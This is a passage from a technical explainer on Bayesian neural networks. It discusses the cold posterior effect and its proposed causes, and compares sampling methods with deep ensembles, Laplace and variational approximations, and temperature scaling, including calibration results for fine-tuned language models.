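Cooling the posterior to temperature $T$ raises the likelihood of each training example to the power $1/T$, as if the dataset contained $1/T$ copies of it. At $T = 0.1$, each example counts ten times. The same exponent applies to the prior and sharpens it.

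Suppose a coin's chance of heads is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, and three tosses all come up heads. The Bayes posterior gives the next toss a 4/5 chance of heads, which is right on average over such coins. At T = 0.1 the three tosses count as thirty, and the probability rises to 31/32, or 0.97, which is overconfident by 17 percentage points.

When the prior and likelihood are correct and predictions are averaged over the exact posterior, no temperature other than 1 can improve the expected NLL. A consistent gain from cooling is therefore evidence of an error in the prior, the likelihood or the sampler.

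Copying the data has less effect as the dataset grows. In the coin example, after 800 heads in 1,000 tosses, the predicted probability of heads is 0.799 at T = 1 and 0.800 at T = 0.1. *Priors Matter* (2025) cites a proof that tempering doesn't affect predictive performance when several conditions hold, including a large sample. Its own experiments are in reinforcement learning, where an agent starts with little data. They tested five temperatures on a set of small video games, with 50 runs at each temperature, and average scores were higher at lower temperatures.

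### Is the sampler at fault?

Mini-batch noise widens the distribution that a sampler produces, so cooling might simply cancel that error. In the earlier example with one weight, the correct variance is 1 and the gradient noise has variance 20. If the sampler injects noise for temperature $T$, the variance of its samples is

$$v = \frac{2T + 20\epsilon}{2 - \epsilon}.$$

With a step size of 0.01, T = 0.9 restores the correct variance. With a step size of 0.1, the best choice is T = 0, the case described earlier in which the sampler should add no noise of its own.

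Wenzel and colleagues tested this explanation by repeating the CIFAR-10 experiment with batches of 32, 64, 128 and 256 images. Going from 32 to 256 images cuts the variance of the noise by a factor of eight, which should move the best temperature towards 1 if noise is the main cause. The best temperature stayed below 1 at every batch size, and the smallest batches gave the best NLL on both tasks. They concluded that mini-batch noise alone can't explain the effect.

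They also tested whether colder posteriors did better because the sampler left out the accept-or-reject step. They generated synthetic data from networks drawn from the prior, so that T = 1 was optimal by construction, and ran both their own sampler and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC). The two agreed closely, and both did best at T = 1. These networks had only ten units per layer, and the test used full-data gradients, so it is weak evidence about sampling errors in large networks.

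For the large networks, they relied on indirect checks. Under exact Langevin dynamics, the momentum of each weight has a known variance, and the average product of a weight and its gradient has a known value. Their sampler passed both checks when it used preconditioning and cyclical steps. These checks detect errors in the local simulation but, like $\hat R$, do not reveal regions that the chain never reached.

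A small number of samples wasn't the cause either. Extrapolating the CIFAR-10 result at T = 1 to infinitely many networks gave an NLL of 0.341, still worse than the cold averages.

The IMDB result has held up less well. Izmailov and colleagues point out that the original experiment gave good results at T = 1 with large batches. When they ran the original code with its default settings at T = 1, accuracy was 85.5% and NLL was 0.35, compared with the published 81% and 0.45. They also ran full-data HMC on the same network at six temperatures from 0.03 to 10. T = 1 gave the best accuracy and NLL, while colder posteriors had a slightly lower ECE. The posterior at T = 1 also beat a deep ensemble on all three scores. Each temperature had only one chain of 40 samples, so small differences between neighbouring temperatures mean little.

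### Data augmentation

Most image classifiers train on randomly flipped, shifted or cropped versions of each picture, a practice called data augmentation. Wenzel and colleagues used it on CIFAR-10. Izmailov and colleagues ran the original code with and without augmentation, using one chain for each setting. They also compared batch normalisation with filter response normalisation, which they used instead in their HMC runs.

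| Normalisation | Augmentation | Accuracy, T = 1 | Accuracy, T = 0.1 | NLL, T = 1 | NLL, T = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch | Yes | 87.46% | 91.12% | 0.376 | 0.282 |
| Filter response | Yes | 85.47% | 89.63% | 0.434 | 0.317 |
| Batch | No | 86.93% | 85.20% | 0.401 | 0.479 |
| Filter response | No | 84.27% | 80.84% | 0.471 | 0.574 |

Cooling helped with augmentation and hurt without it, whichever normalisation the network used. The type of normalisation therefore doesn't explain the effect.

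However, turning off augmentation removed the effect by making the cold posterior much worse, while the posterior at T = 1 also became about one point less accurate. The best result in the table still comes from a cold posterior with augmentation. A practitioner who wants the highest accuracy on images will normally use augmentation and must still choose a temperature.

Kapoor, Maddox and colleagues explain why augmentation and cooling go together in *On Uncertainty, Tempering, and Data Augmentation in Bayesian Classification* (2022). Suppose each image $x_i$ has $K$ altered versions $t_1(x_i), \dots, t_K(x_i)$, and the sampler picks one at random whenever it uses the image. Averaged over these choices, the gradient is that of the energy

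$$U_{\text{aug}}(w) = -\log p(w) - \sum_{i} \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k} \log p(y_i \mid t_k(x_i), w).$$

Each of the $K$ versions of an image has $1/K$ of the normal weight, so together they count as one example. If the versions are informative, this weighting understates the evidence and makes the posterior too wide. Setting the likelihood temperature to $1/K$ would give every version full weight.

Weighting each of an example's $K$ augmented versions by $1/K$ would usually overcorrect. That weight is exactly right if the versions are identical, since they then add no information, while full weight is right if the network's predictions on them are completely independent. Real versions fall between these extremes, so the right temperature should lie between $1/K$ and 1. *How Tempering Fixes Data Augmentation in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2022) supports this argument by modeling the correlation between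 versions explicitly. It proves that tempering approximates the resulting Bayes posterior and shows that the two match in simplified settings.

In *Data augmentation in Bayesian neural networks and the cold posterior effect*, Nabarro, Fortuin and colleagues (2021) built models that include augmentation through a valid likelihood, for example by averaging the network's outputs over the altered versions of an image. The cold posterior effect persisted, which rules out an invalid likelihood as the only cause. The result is still compatible with a model that gives too little weight to each image, since a valid likelihood can fail to describe how the labels arose.

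### Labels that several people agreed on

CIFAR-10's creators left out ambiguous images. Aitchison (2020) argues in *A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks* that this selection makes each label stronger evidence than the usual likelihood assumes.

His model has $S$ people label every image independently, and the dataset keeps only the images on which they all agree. The probability that all of them choose class $y$ is

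$$p(y \mid x, w)^S,$$

which is the ordinary likelihood at a temperature of $1/S$. If three people each call a picture a cat with probability 0.9 and a dog with probability 0.1, they all say "cat" with probability 0.729 and all say "dog" with probability 0.001. Among pictures that enter the dataset, the label is therefore "cat" 99.9% of the time. A network that correctly predicts 0.9 for a single labeller would be underconfident by about ten points on test images selected in the same way.

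In simulations with this kind of selection, the best temperature fell roughly as $1/S$. The match wasn't exact because standard training ignores the discarded images, which also carry information. An image that people disagree about probably lies near the boundary between classes.

Aitchison then tested the idea on real labels:

- **Galaxy photographs.** About 50 volunteers had classified each galaxy in this collection. Aitchison compared a random subset with one made of the galaxies that volunteers agreed on most. As the temperature fell, the test error changed by a factor of about three on the agreed subset and by only about 20% on the random one.
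- **Fifty labels per image.** Another research team had collected about 50 labels for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Aitchison trained on these images and tested on the usual training set. Cooling helped a great deal when each image had one label, and very little when the network saw all 50.
- **Random errors.** When Aitchison replaced some CIFAR-10 labels with noisy ones, the benefit of cooling shrank and eventually reversed.

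The experiment with 50 labels is weaker evidence than it looks, because 50 labels make the likelihood about 50 times as strong, which in effect already cools the posterior. Aitchison accepts this, but replies that a Bayesian should condition on all the labels people gave. The noise experiment is harder to dismiss. If the prior over weights were the main problem, changing the labels should have mattered little. The remaining effect on the random galaxies may have come from augmentation, since the training used random rotations.

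### A likelihood that expects noisy labels

Kapoor and colleagues reach a similar conclusion without relying on an account of how labellers behave. A softmax classifier has no direct setting for the noise level, as a regression model does, and they argue that by default it assumes far too much noise for clean benchmarks.

Consider one training image, and suppose the model initially treats all possible sets of class probabilities as equally plausible. Observing one label among $C$ classes then gives the true class an average probability of $2/(C+1)$. With 100 classes, the model is only 2% confident in a label it has just seen. A likelihood temperature $T$ acts as if the same label had appeared $1/T$ times, which raises this confidence to

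$$\frac{1 + 1/T}{C + 1/T},$$

or 50.5% at T = 0.01. Real networks don't start from this flat distribution, and a network's prior may make the posterior more or less confident than the formula suggests. HMC samples of a network trained without augmentation were often very confident at T = 1, as described earlier. The calculation shows that the softmax likelihood does little to demand confidence, and that the rest depends on the prior.

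Their alternative keeps the ordinary likelihood and adds a prior that favours confident predictions on the training images, regardless of the class predicted. A parameter $\alpha$ sets the prior's strength. With 100 classes, $\alpha = 0.01$ gives the same 50.5% as a temperature of 0.01.

In experiments with an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, sampled using cyclical SGLD with data augmentation, the standard likelihood gave its best accuracy at $T = 0.001$. With the new prior and $\alpha = 10^{-6}$, accuracy was nearly the same at all temperatures, and close to the best at $T = 1$. This removed the cold posterior effect, but the modeller now has to choose $\alpha$ instead of $T$. The new prior applies only at the training inputs, so it doesn't require the network to be confident everywhere.

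Researchers disagree about whether a tempered likelihood is Bayesian. If a model gives two classes probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, tempering at T = 0.5 squares them to 0.49 and 0.09, which sum to 0.58 instead of 1. Wenzel and colleagues considered assigning the missing 0.42 to an extra class that never appears in the data, but rejected the idea as incoherent. Kapoor and colleagues find it reasonable. In Aitchison's model, the missing 0.42 is the probability that two labellers disagree, in which case the image never enters the dataset.

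### Priors

Wenzel and colleagues suspected that the prior caused the cold posterior effect. When they drew ResNets from a normal prior with variance 1, each untrained network put most of its probability on the same few classes for nearly every CIFAR-10 image, which makes this an odd prior for a classifier. However, changing the variance didn't remove the effect. Making a simple fully connected network deeper or wider lowered the temperature at which it predicted best, which suggests that the effect grows with capacity.

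Fortuin and colleagues, in work published in 2022, replaced the normal prior with others, and Arbel and colleagues report that heavy-tailed priors, which allow more large weights, reduced the cold posterior effect. But Kapoor and colleagues note that neither heavy-tailed nor correlated priors removed it in convolutional networks with data augmentation. For fully connected networks on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, the effect to be explained was only about 0.25 percentage points of accuracy. Three families of prior also performed similarly in the HMC runs of Izmailov and colleagues, which suggests that the choice of family matters little.

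A bad prior can cause the cold posterior effect by itself. *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (2021) tested the three factors in its title separately and reproduced the effect with each one alone. Augmentation is therefore sufficient but not necessary for the effect, and finding one cause in one experiment doesn't rule out the others elsewhere.

### Underfitting

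*On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) offers a condition that covers several of these causes. A wrong prior or likelihood produces a cold posterior effect only if the Bayes posterior underfits, meaning that its networks fit the data less well than they could. A short calculation shows why cooling addresses this. The average energy $U$ of the sampled networks changes with temperature at the rate

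$$\frac{d}{dT}\,\mathbb{E}_T[U] = \frac{\mathrm{Var}_T(U)}{T^2},$$

which is never negative. Lowering the temperature therefore always lowers the average energy, the sum of the training loss and the penalty on the weights. If the posterior was underfitting, predictions on new data improve too. If it already fitted well, cooling mainly removes disagreement between the networks and brings back the overconfidence of a single one.

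The same work shows that a posterior with T below 1 is also a proper Bayes posterior for a different prior and likelihood, both of which depend on T. Tuning the temperature then means searching a family of models for one that is less wrong. This makes cooling easier to justify in principle, but it doesn't identify which assumption in the original model was wrong.

### Approximations that are too wide in the wrong place

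A cold posterior effect can also arise when the prior and likelihood are both correct. In *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance*, Odgers, Riegler and colleagues (2026) studied the common approximation that fits an independent normal distribution to each weight. They proved that in linear regression this approximation is too narrow for the weights overall, as researchers usually expect, but too wide for predictions on inputs like the training data.

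In a model with two weights of prior variance 1, training inputs whose two entries are always equal constrain the sum of the weights but not their difference. If the data raise the precision in the direction of the sum from 1 to 21, the exact posterior gives the prediction for an input of length 1 in that direction a variance of 1/21, or 0.048. The approximation can't represent the correlation between the weights, and gives each one the variance it would have if the other were known, 1/11, or 0.091. The variance of the prediction is then also 0.091, almost double the exact value.

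When the input's entries have opposite signs, the approximation underestimates the variance instead. It still gives 0.091, but the exact variance is 1 because the data don't constrain the difference between the weights.

The problem gets worse with more weights, because each weight receives a smaller share of the same information. Cooling the approximation multiplies all its variances by $T$ and doesn't change its mean, so we can calculate the temperature that restores the exact variance. In the table, the precision along the data is fixed at 21.

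| Weights | Approximate variance | Exact variance along the data | Temperature that matches it | Exact variance across the data | Temperature that matches it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.091 | 0.048 | 0.52 | 1 | 11 |
| 1,024 | 0.981 | 0.048 | 0.049 | 1 | 1.02 |

With 1,024 weights, the data have almost no effect on the approximation's predictive uncertainty, and its variance is close to that of the prior. Odgers and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations, where the approximation with 1,024 weights at T = 1 predicted far worse than the single most probable setting of the weights, which has no epistemic uncertainty.

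Their main theorem is that, in any linear regression with a correct likelihood and a normal prior of equal variance for every weight, the approximate variance averaged over the training inputs is never smaller than the exact variance. They also fitted models with 500 fixed nonlinear features to public regression datasets and compared the predictions with the exact posterior, using several measures of distance. The best temperature was always below 1 on training inputs and similar test inputs. It was always higher than that on test inputs from a different distribution, and often above 1.

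The evidence for neural networks is limited so far. Odgers and colleagues fitted two small networks to the same points on a wave. Both followed the data reasonably well, but the network with 512 units per layer had much wider intervals than the one with 16.

### Seven approximations compared

In *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks*, Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin tested whether the method or the prior matters more. They ran seven approximate methods and an SGD baseline on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, with four families of prior and temperatures from 1 down to $10^{-7}$. They left out data augmentation because it is one known cause of the effect.

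Two of the methods used mean-field variational inference, the approximation just described. A third used a Laplace approximation that also ignores correlations between weights. The other four train a group of networks together and push either their weights or their outputs apart.

- **Mean-field methods** showed a pronounced cold posterior effect, and were the weakest overall even at their best temperatures.
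- **The Laplace approximation** was also sensitive to temperature, though less consistently. It did well on NLL but badly on ECE.
- **Groups of networks** changed little with temperature and often matched or beat the SGD baseline. Those pushed apart in their outputs were slightly more sensitive.

The choice of prior family made little difference to any of the four scores. The curves for normal, Laplace, Cauchy and Student-t priors mostly overlapped for a given method and dataset.

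These results fit the theory of Odgers and colleagues. In linear regression, a Laplace approximation that ignores correlations between weights gives the same variances as the mean-field fit, so it should benefit from cooling for the same reason. The results also show that cooling can help without data augmentation, which one might doubt from the HMC results alone.

The comparison is limited as evidence about sampling because none of the seven methods is a Markov chain sampler. Fortuin's earlier work found that heavy-tailed priors did help with stochastic-gradient MCMC. Cheng and colleagues also kept the width of each prior fixed and chose the training settings by accuracy instead of calibration. They tried no temperature above 1, so the study can show that an approximation was too wide but not that one was too narrow.

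### When cooling cures underconfidence and when it causes overconfidence

Suppose the score for an input has mean 4 and variance 25 across the posterior, and cooling multiplies the variance by T. MacKay's approximation gives the following probabilities. The last two columns show the gap between confidence and accuracy for two groups of such predictions, one right 90% of the time and the other 77%.

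| Temperature | Probability | Gap if 90% are right | Gap if 77% are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.65 | −0.25 | −0.12 |
| 1 | 0.77 | −0.13 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.13 |
| 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.08 | 0.21 |

At T = 1, the posterior is underconfident for the more accurate group and calibrated for the other. Moderate cooling corrects the first group's predictions but makes the second group's overconfident, and cooling too far makes both overconfident. A Bayesian average can therefore correct a single network's overconfidence on one task and produce underconfident predictions on another, depending on how wide its posterior is relative to its errors.

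Cooling is therefore the opposite of discounting the data. Kawasaki and Holzmann gave 2,992 examples the weight of 60, which is a likelihood temperature of about 50. Wenzel and colleagues got their best results by counting every example at least ten times. Both can be right, because the posteriors were wrong in opposite directions. Discounting suits a posterior that is too narrow, for example because the dataset contains duplicates or only a few weights are random, while cooling suits one that is too wide.

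Several errors can also be present at once and partly cancel. If three people had to agree on each label, the correct likelihood temperature is 1/3. If the dataset instead contains every image twice, the correct temperature is 2. With both, it is 2/3, and someone who found this value by tuning would see only a mild cold posterior effect, with no sign that two larger errors produced it.

The best temperature also depends on the score used for tuning. On IMDB, ECE was best at colder temperatures than accuracy and NLL were, so the temperature that gives the best predictions overall may not give the best-calibrated ones.

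## Does sampling beat deep ensembles, Gaussian approximations and temperature scaling?

Sampling usually gives better probabilities than a single trained network, but on test data that resemble the training data it is not clearly better than methods that need less computation. After temperature scaling, a single network's probabilities are nearly as good as those from several Bayesian approximations. Deep ensembles match or beat samplers that average the same number of networks, though samplers can need less training. Bayesian methods help most when there are few training examples, but most of the evidence for this comes from variational methods, not Markov chain samplers.

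### How the rivals work

The separately trained networks in a deep ensemble usually end up in different regions of weight space, so they disagree on difficult inputs. The ensemble weights the networks equally, but ordinary training stops near a minimum of the loss, and nothing makes it reach each region in proportion to its posterior probability. Deep ensembles therefore don't generally sample from the true posterior, although *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) describes them as doing so in principle.

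The Laplace approximation starts from one trained network with weights $w^*$. Near that point the energy $U$ is roughly quadratic:

$$U(w) \approx U(w^*) + \tfrac{1}{2}(w-w^*)^\top H\,(w-w^*),$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $U$. This gives a normal distribution with mean $w^*$ and covariance $H^{-1}$, so the weights vary least in the directions where the loss rises most steeply. For a network with a million weights, $H$ has $10^{12}$ entries, so practical versions keep only part of it, such as one compressed block per layer.

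Variational inference chooses a simple family of distributions $q(w)$, often an independent normal distribution for each weight, and finds the member that minimises

$$-\mathbb{E}_{q}\bigl[\log p(\mathcal{D} \mid w)\bigr] + \mathrm{KL}\bigl(q \,\|\, p(w)\bigr).$$

The first term is low when networks drawn from $q$ fit the data. The second, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, grows as $q$ moves away from the prior. Minimizing their sum selects the member of the family closest to the posterior, measured by the same divergence.

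Researchers often narrow both approximations by hand. In *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning*, Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues (2020) divided most of the second term in the variational objective by 1,000 to 100,000. They also multiplied the Laplace noise by a factor tuned on validation data, between 0.004 and 0.48 for their CIFAR networks. These changes have much the same effect as cooling, which Cheng and colleagues found to help approximations of this kind.

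Temperature scaling, as described earlier, divides a trained network's scores by one number $T$ fitted on validation data:

$$p_k = \frac{\exp(z_k/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}.$$

Temperature scaling can adjust an averaged prediction, with the logarithms of the averaged probabilities as the scores $z_k$. A $T$ below 1 raises confidence. For example, $T = 0.5$ changes averaged probabilities of 0.70 and 0.30 to 0.845 and 0.155. Temperature scaling can therefore also correct underconfidence, such as that of the Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) averages on CIFAR-10.

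### What a fair comparison needs

Suppose classifier A is right 90% of the time on a two-class task and always 99% confident, while classifier B is right 88% of the time and always 88% confident. B has the better (lower) negative log-likelihood (NLL), 0.367 against 0.470. Temperature scaling lowers A's confidence to 90% and its NLL to 0.325 but leaves B unchanged, so A is the better classifier after both are scaled.

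Ashukha and colleagues found such changes in ranking. On CIFAR-10, dropout, variational inference and a Laplace approximation had better NLL than a single network before temperature scaling. After scaling, the single network came close to them on all but one architecture. On CIFAR-100, deep ensembles moved to first place on two architectures after temperature scaling. Ashukha and colleagues therefore compared methods by the log-likelihood at the best temperature. To estimate it without a validation set, they split the test set in half, fitted $T$ on one half, measured on the other, and averaged over five random splits.

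A fair comparison also needs equal compute for both prediction and training. Methods should average the same number of networks, because each network needs its own pass at prediction time. Training compute differs between methods too. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Sommer and colleagues described earlier, for example, the samplers had better NLL than the deep ensemble but used about twice the compute.

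### How many ensemble members is a sampler worth?

To put different methods on one scale, Ashukha and colleagues defined the deep ensemble equivalent. For a method that averages $k$ networks, it is the size of the smallest deep ensemble that does as well:

$$\mathrm{DEE}(k) = \min\bigl\{\, l \ge 1 : \mathrm{CLL}_{\text{ensemble}}(l) \ge \mathrm{CLL}_{\text{method}}(k) \,\bigr\},$$

where CLL is the log-likelihood at the best temperature, with straight-line interpolation between whole numbers. If ensembles of two and three networks score −0.12 and −0.11, a method that scores −0.115 with 50 networks is worth 2.5 ensemble members.

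They trained 128 networks for each of four architectures on both CIFAR datasets, plus 50 networks on ImageNet. The methods fell into three groups below deep ensembles:

- **Cyclical SGLD and snapshot ensembles** came closest, and on CIFAR their worth grew almost in proportion to the number of networks. Snapshot ensembles use a similar cyclical schedule but add no noise, and save one network at the end of each cycle.
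- **SWAG and fast geometric ensembling** collect networks around a single trained solution. They did worse, and extra networks soon stopped helping.
- **Dropout, variational inference and the Laplace approximation** did worst.

Many of these methods average dozens of networks but perform only as well as a handful of independently trained ones. Finding networks in several separate regions of weight space appears to matter more than describing one region well.

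Snapshot ensembles typically beat cyclical SGLD, although they are not samplers. This doesn't show that the injected noise is useless, because each snapshot network trained for 40 epochs and each cyclical SGLD network for about 17. The sampler may also have had little noise, because Ashukha and colleagues based their code on the original cyclical sampler, which, as noted earlier, accidentally sampled a very cold posterior.

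The ranking depends on whether training compute or prediction compute matters more. Each ensemble member took 300 or 400 epochs to train. On average, the methods that save networks during one long training run matched deep ensembles on CIFAR with a fifth to a half as many epochs. But they needed more networks, so prediction took up to 25 times as much compute, and a poor choice of step size or cycle length could cancel the reduction in training. Someone who trains a model once and uses it millions of times would usually prefer the deep ensemble.

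Giving each network in the average a different randomly flipped and cropped copy of the test image adds no forward passes, and it improved most methods on ImageNet. With these altered copies, dropout, variational inference and the Laplace approximation did only about as well as a single network that also used them.

The deep ensemble equivalent is a poor measure of overconfidence because temperature scaling removes most of it before the score is calculated. The score's correlation with accuracy is then above 0.95, so it mainly ranks methods by accuracy.

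### A better score can come from a worse posterior

If a sampler beats its rivals, it may not be because it found the posterior. *Quality of Uncertainty Quantification for Bayesian Neural Network Inference* (Yao, Pan and colleagues, 2019) compared ten methods with long HMC runs on problems small enough to plot. In one problem, the training inputs lay between −4 and −1 and between 1 and 4, while the test inputs also covered the gap. HMC's intervals widened in the gap. Probabilistic backpropagation, an approximate method, gave the same average prediction, but its intervals there were far too narrow. It still had the better test log-likelihood, −0.25 against HMC's −0.42, because the true curve happened to pass through its narrow band.

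Yao and colleagues designed a second problem in which the prior suited the data, so that a faithful approximation to the posterior should also predict well. The network had one hidden layer of 50 units and was trained on 82 points. The table shows six of the methods. A higher log-likelihood is better, and the intervals should contain 95% of the true values.

| Method | Log-likelihood | Root mean squared error | Coverage | Average interval width |
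|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC (reference) | −1.40 | 0.85 | 86% | 1.79 |
| Stochastic-gradient HMC | −1.27 | 1.18 | 86% | 2.62 |
| SGLD | −3.60 | 0.86 | 75% | 1.37 |
| Deep ensemble | −6.65 | 0.90 | 84% | 1.50 |
| Dropout | −5.99 | 1.45 | 60% | 1.64 |
| Variational inference | −41.12 | 2.33 | 46% | 1.67 |

The scores are a better guide here, but still not a reliable one. Stochastic-gradient HMC matched the reference on coverage and had a slightly better log-likelihood, but its intervals were 46% wider. SGLD's intervals were too narrow, whereas mini-batch noise near a single peak makes them too wide. Its chains may have explored too little of the posterior.

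Even the reference covered only 86% of the true values. About a third of the test points lay in the middle of the range, which had only two training points, so this test partly measures predictions away from the data.

### Sampling around a trained network

The sampler of Paulin and colleagues, which goes forwards and then backwards through the mini-batches, does well in their calibration tests. It aims to sample only part of the posterior. Each run trains a network for 15 epochs, averages the weights over 5 more (stochastic weight averaging), and then samples near the averaged weights for 40 epochs, discarding the samples from the first 10.

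To keep the sampler nearby, they add a penalty on the distance from the averaged weights:

$$U^*(w) = U(w) + \frac{1}{2\rho^2}\|w - w^*\|^2, \qquad \rho = \frac{1}{\sqrt{50}} \approx 0.14.$$

With a prior of variance 1, this penalty is 50 times as strong as the prior. Chains started near the same trained network soon reached the same average training loss, so the sampler appears to explore this restricted target well. But the target is a small part of the posterior, and the method is closer to a deep ensemble with local sampling around each member.

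The experiments used 64 independent runs on each of three image datasets, grouped into ensembles of up to 16: Fashion-MNIST, photographs of people with blonde or brown hair, and chest X-rays with or without pneumonia. The sampled ensembles were slightly more accurate than ordinary ensembles of the same size and had clearly better NLL and calibration. On Fashion-MNIST, they also did better than stochastic-gradient HMC and its cyclical version, which tried to sample the whole posterior in the same number of epochs.

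Another test used a network with 73 million weights on CIFAR-10, with four runs and no ensembles. It measured adaptive calibration error, which compares probabilities with frequencies for every class, using bins that hold equal numbers of predictions. These values cannot be compared with the ECE values elsewhere, because most of the ten class probabilities are close to zero.

| Method | Epochs | Accuracy | NLL | Adaptive calibration error |
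|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 22 | 87.3% | 0.548 | 0.0150 |
| Weight averaging | 30 | 89.4% | 0.562 | 0.0138 |
| Sampling | 90 | 89.8% | 0.309 | 0.0054 |

Calibration error fell by 61% compared with weight averaging, while accuracy barely changed, so the gain in NLL comes mostly from better probabilities. This is good evidence that sampling reduces calibration error, but weak evidence that it is the best way to do so. The sampled average combined many networks and had three times the training of the weight-averaged network. The same number of epochs could have trained an ordinary ensemble of three networks. Paulin and colleagues also didn't apply temperature scaling to the ordinary networks, which might have removed much of the difference.

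The sampler's success on the X-ray task may depend partly on cooling. The researchers expanded 5,217 training images to 47,400 with random alterations and summed the loss over all of them, so each original image counts about nine times. This sharpens the posterior much as a likelihood temperature of 0.11 would.

### Small tables of data

Temperature scaling needs examples that the network has not trained on, and these are scarce in small datasets. *Bayesian Neural Network Versus Ex-Post Calibration For Prediction Uncertainty* (Borgohain, Ackermann and Loaiza-Maya, 2022) tested whether a Bayesian network is a better choice in such cases. It used 20 public datasets with 194 to 35,000 rows, plus a synthetic one, and turned each into a two-class problem. The network had two hidden layers of four units. The Bayesian version used variational inference with a normal distribution that captures some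 correlations between weights.

The competing methods were three corrections fitted to held-out data. Logistic calibration (Platt scaling) is temperature scaling with an added offset. Beta calibration uses a more flexible curve, and isotonic calibration can fit any rising step function. The table gives each method's average rank by NLL, where 1 is best.

| Method | Average rank |
|---|---|
| Variational network | 2.10 |
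| Beta calibration | 2.67 |
| No correction | 2.76 |
| Logistic calibration | 3.19 |
| Isotonic calibration | 4.29 |

Only isotonic calibration differed clearly from the variational network, and it did worse. It is a flexible correction, so it can do badly when it has few examples to learn from. On a breast cancer dataset with 194 rows, it raised the NLL from 0.585 to 1.778. Logistic calibration, which has only two parameters, raised it to 0.595.

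The variational network's lead depends largely on three datasets where the ordinary network's NLL equals the score for always predicting the overall class frequencies. For example, one dataset has ten equally common classes, so the two-class version is split 10% to 90%. Always predicting those frequencies scores $-0.1\ln 0.1 - 0.9\ln 0.9 = 0.325$, the same as the ordinary network, while the variational network scored 0.0002. The ordinary network had learned nothing, probably because training failed with only four units per layer, so no correction of its outputs could help. Without these three datasets, the variational network's average rank is about 2.3, against 2.4 for beta calibration.

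On tables this small, variational inference was about as good as correcting an ordinary network, and it could use all the data for training. The comparison left out Markov chain samplers, even though they are practical for networks of this size. The result also differs from experience in medical imaging. Xu, Arias-Londoño and Godino-Llorente (2026), in *Confidence—Uncertainty Boundary Calibration for Bayesian Deep Learning in Medical Image Analysis*, argue that the uncertainty estimates of Bayesian networks often get worse with small samples, and that variational networks also need an explicit calibration step.

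### Fine-tuned language models

Fine-tuning a large language model on a few hundred examples brings together a very flexible model and very little data. Researchers usually adapt such a model with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the pretrained weights $W_0$ of a layer fixed and learns a small correction:

$$W = W_0 + BA.$$

If $W_0$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 8, $B$ and $A$ together hold only 65,536, few enough to make a Bayesian treatment practical.

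Samplawski and colleagues compared ordinary LoRA with seven alternatives, none of which is a Markov chain sampler. Three are recent methods designed for LoRA. BLoB uses variational inference over the matrix $A$. ScalaBL, which the same group developed, uses variational inference over only as many numbers as the LoRA rank. Training-free Bayesianization (TFB) adds as much noise to a trained adapter as it can without noticeably raising the loss on the training set. The other four are temperature scaling, dropout, a Laplace approximation and an ensemble of ten adapters.

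The next table shows the ECE of an 8-billion-parameter model on Winogrande, a test in which the model chooses which of two people or things a sentence refers to.

| Method | 160 examples | 640 | 2,558 | 10,234 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.264 | 0.227 | 0.170 | 0.053 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.132 | 0.126 | 0.103 | 0.058 |
| Ensemble of ten adapters | 0.252 | 0.198 | 0.119 | 0.052 |
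| Laplace approximation | 0.177 | 0.189 | 0.099 | 0.023 |
| BLoB | 0.126 | 0.108 | 0.066 | 0.035 |
| ScalaBL | 0.152 | 0.125 | 0.041 | 0.023 |

After ordinary fine-tuning on 160 examples, the model was right 71.7% of the time. Its ECE of 0.264 was close to its error rate of 0.283, so it assigned a probability close to 1 to nearly every answer it chose. The ensemble barely helped, presumably because all its members started from the same pretrained model and overfitted the same examples. BLoB halved the ECE and was two percentage points more accurate.

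With 160 training examples, temperature scaling did almost as well as BLoB, but the researchers fitted the temperature on 30,164 further labelled examples, nearly 190 times as many as the model trained on. In practice, anyone who had those labels would train on them. Holding back a tenth of the 160 examples would leave 16 for fitting the temperature, which would make it unreliable, so the variational methods could have a larger lead in a real small-data problem than the table suggests. Even with so many labels, temperature scaling left an ECE of 0.132. Either one temperature can't correct this kind of error, or the validation examples were easier than the test examples.

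The number of passes through the training set changes across the table, as well as the number of examples. Each run took 5,000 steps with four examples per step, so the model went through the smallest training set 125 times and the largest about twice. Some of the overconfidence in the first column may come from long training, as Khan and Misri found for their message-routing model. Stopping earlier is another remedy that takes little compute, but this test didn't include it.

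A low ECE can also be misleading. On the same task with 160 examples, the variational method BLoB gave a 0.6-billion-parameter model an ECE of 0.020, against 0.407 for ordinary fine-tuning. But it removed the overconfidence because the model learned nothing. The model's accuracy was 50.2%, which is chance, and its NLL of 0.694 is the score for always giving each answer a probability of 50%.

Temperature scaling is hard to beat when the pretrained model can already answer most of the questions correctly. The next table gives results for the 8-billion-parameter model on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions.

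| Method | Accuracy | ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 91.2% | 0.079 | 0.833 |
| Temperature scaling | 91.2% | 0.028 | 0.277 |
| Ensemble of ten adapters | 91.7% | 0.065 | 0.640 |
| Laplace approximation | 87.9% | 0.429 | 0.853 |
| BLoB | 91.7% | 0.030 | 0.258 |
| ScalaBL | 92.2% | 0.036 | 0.264 |
| TFB | 91.1% | 0.065 | 0.578 |

The Laplace approximation was severely underconfident. Its ECE was 0.429, and overconfidence can account for at most 0.121 of that, the share of answers it got wrong, so most of the ECE must come from underconfidence. The approximation's distribution over the adapter weights was evidently far too wide. Larger models also had less overconfidence to correct. On this task, the ECE of ordinary fine-tuning fell from 0.363 for the smallest model tested to 0.057 for one with 14 billion parameters.

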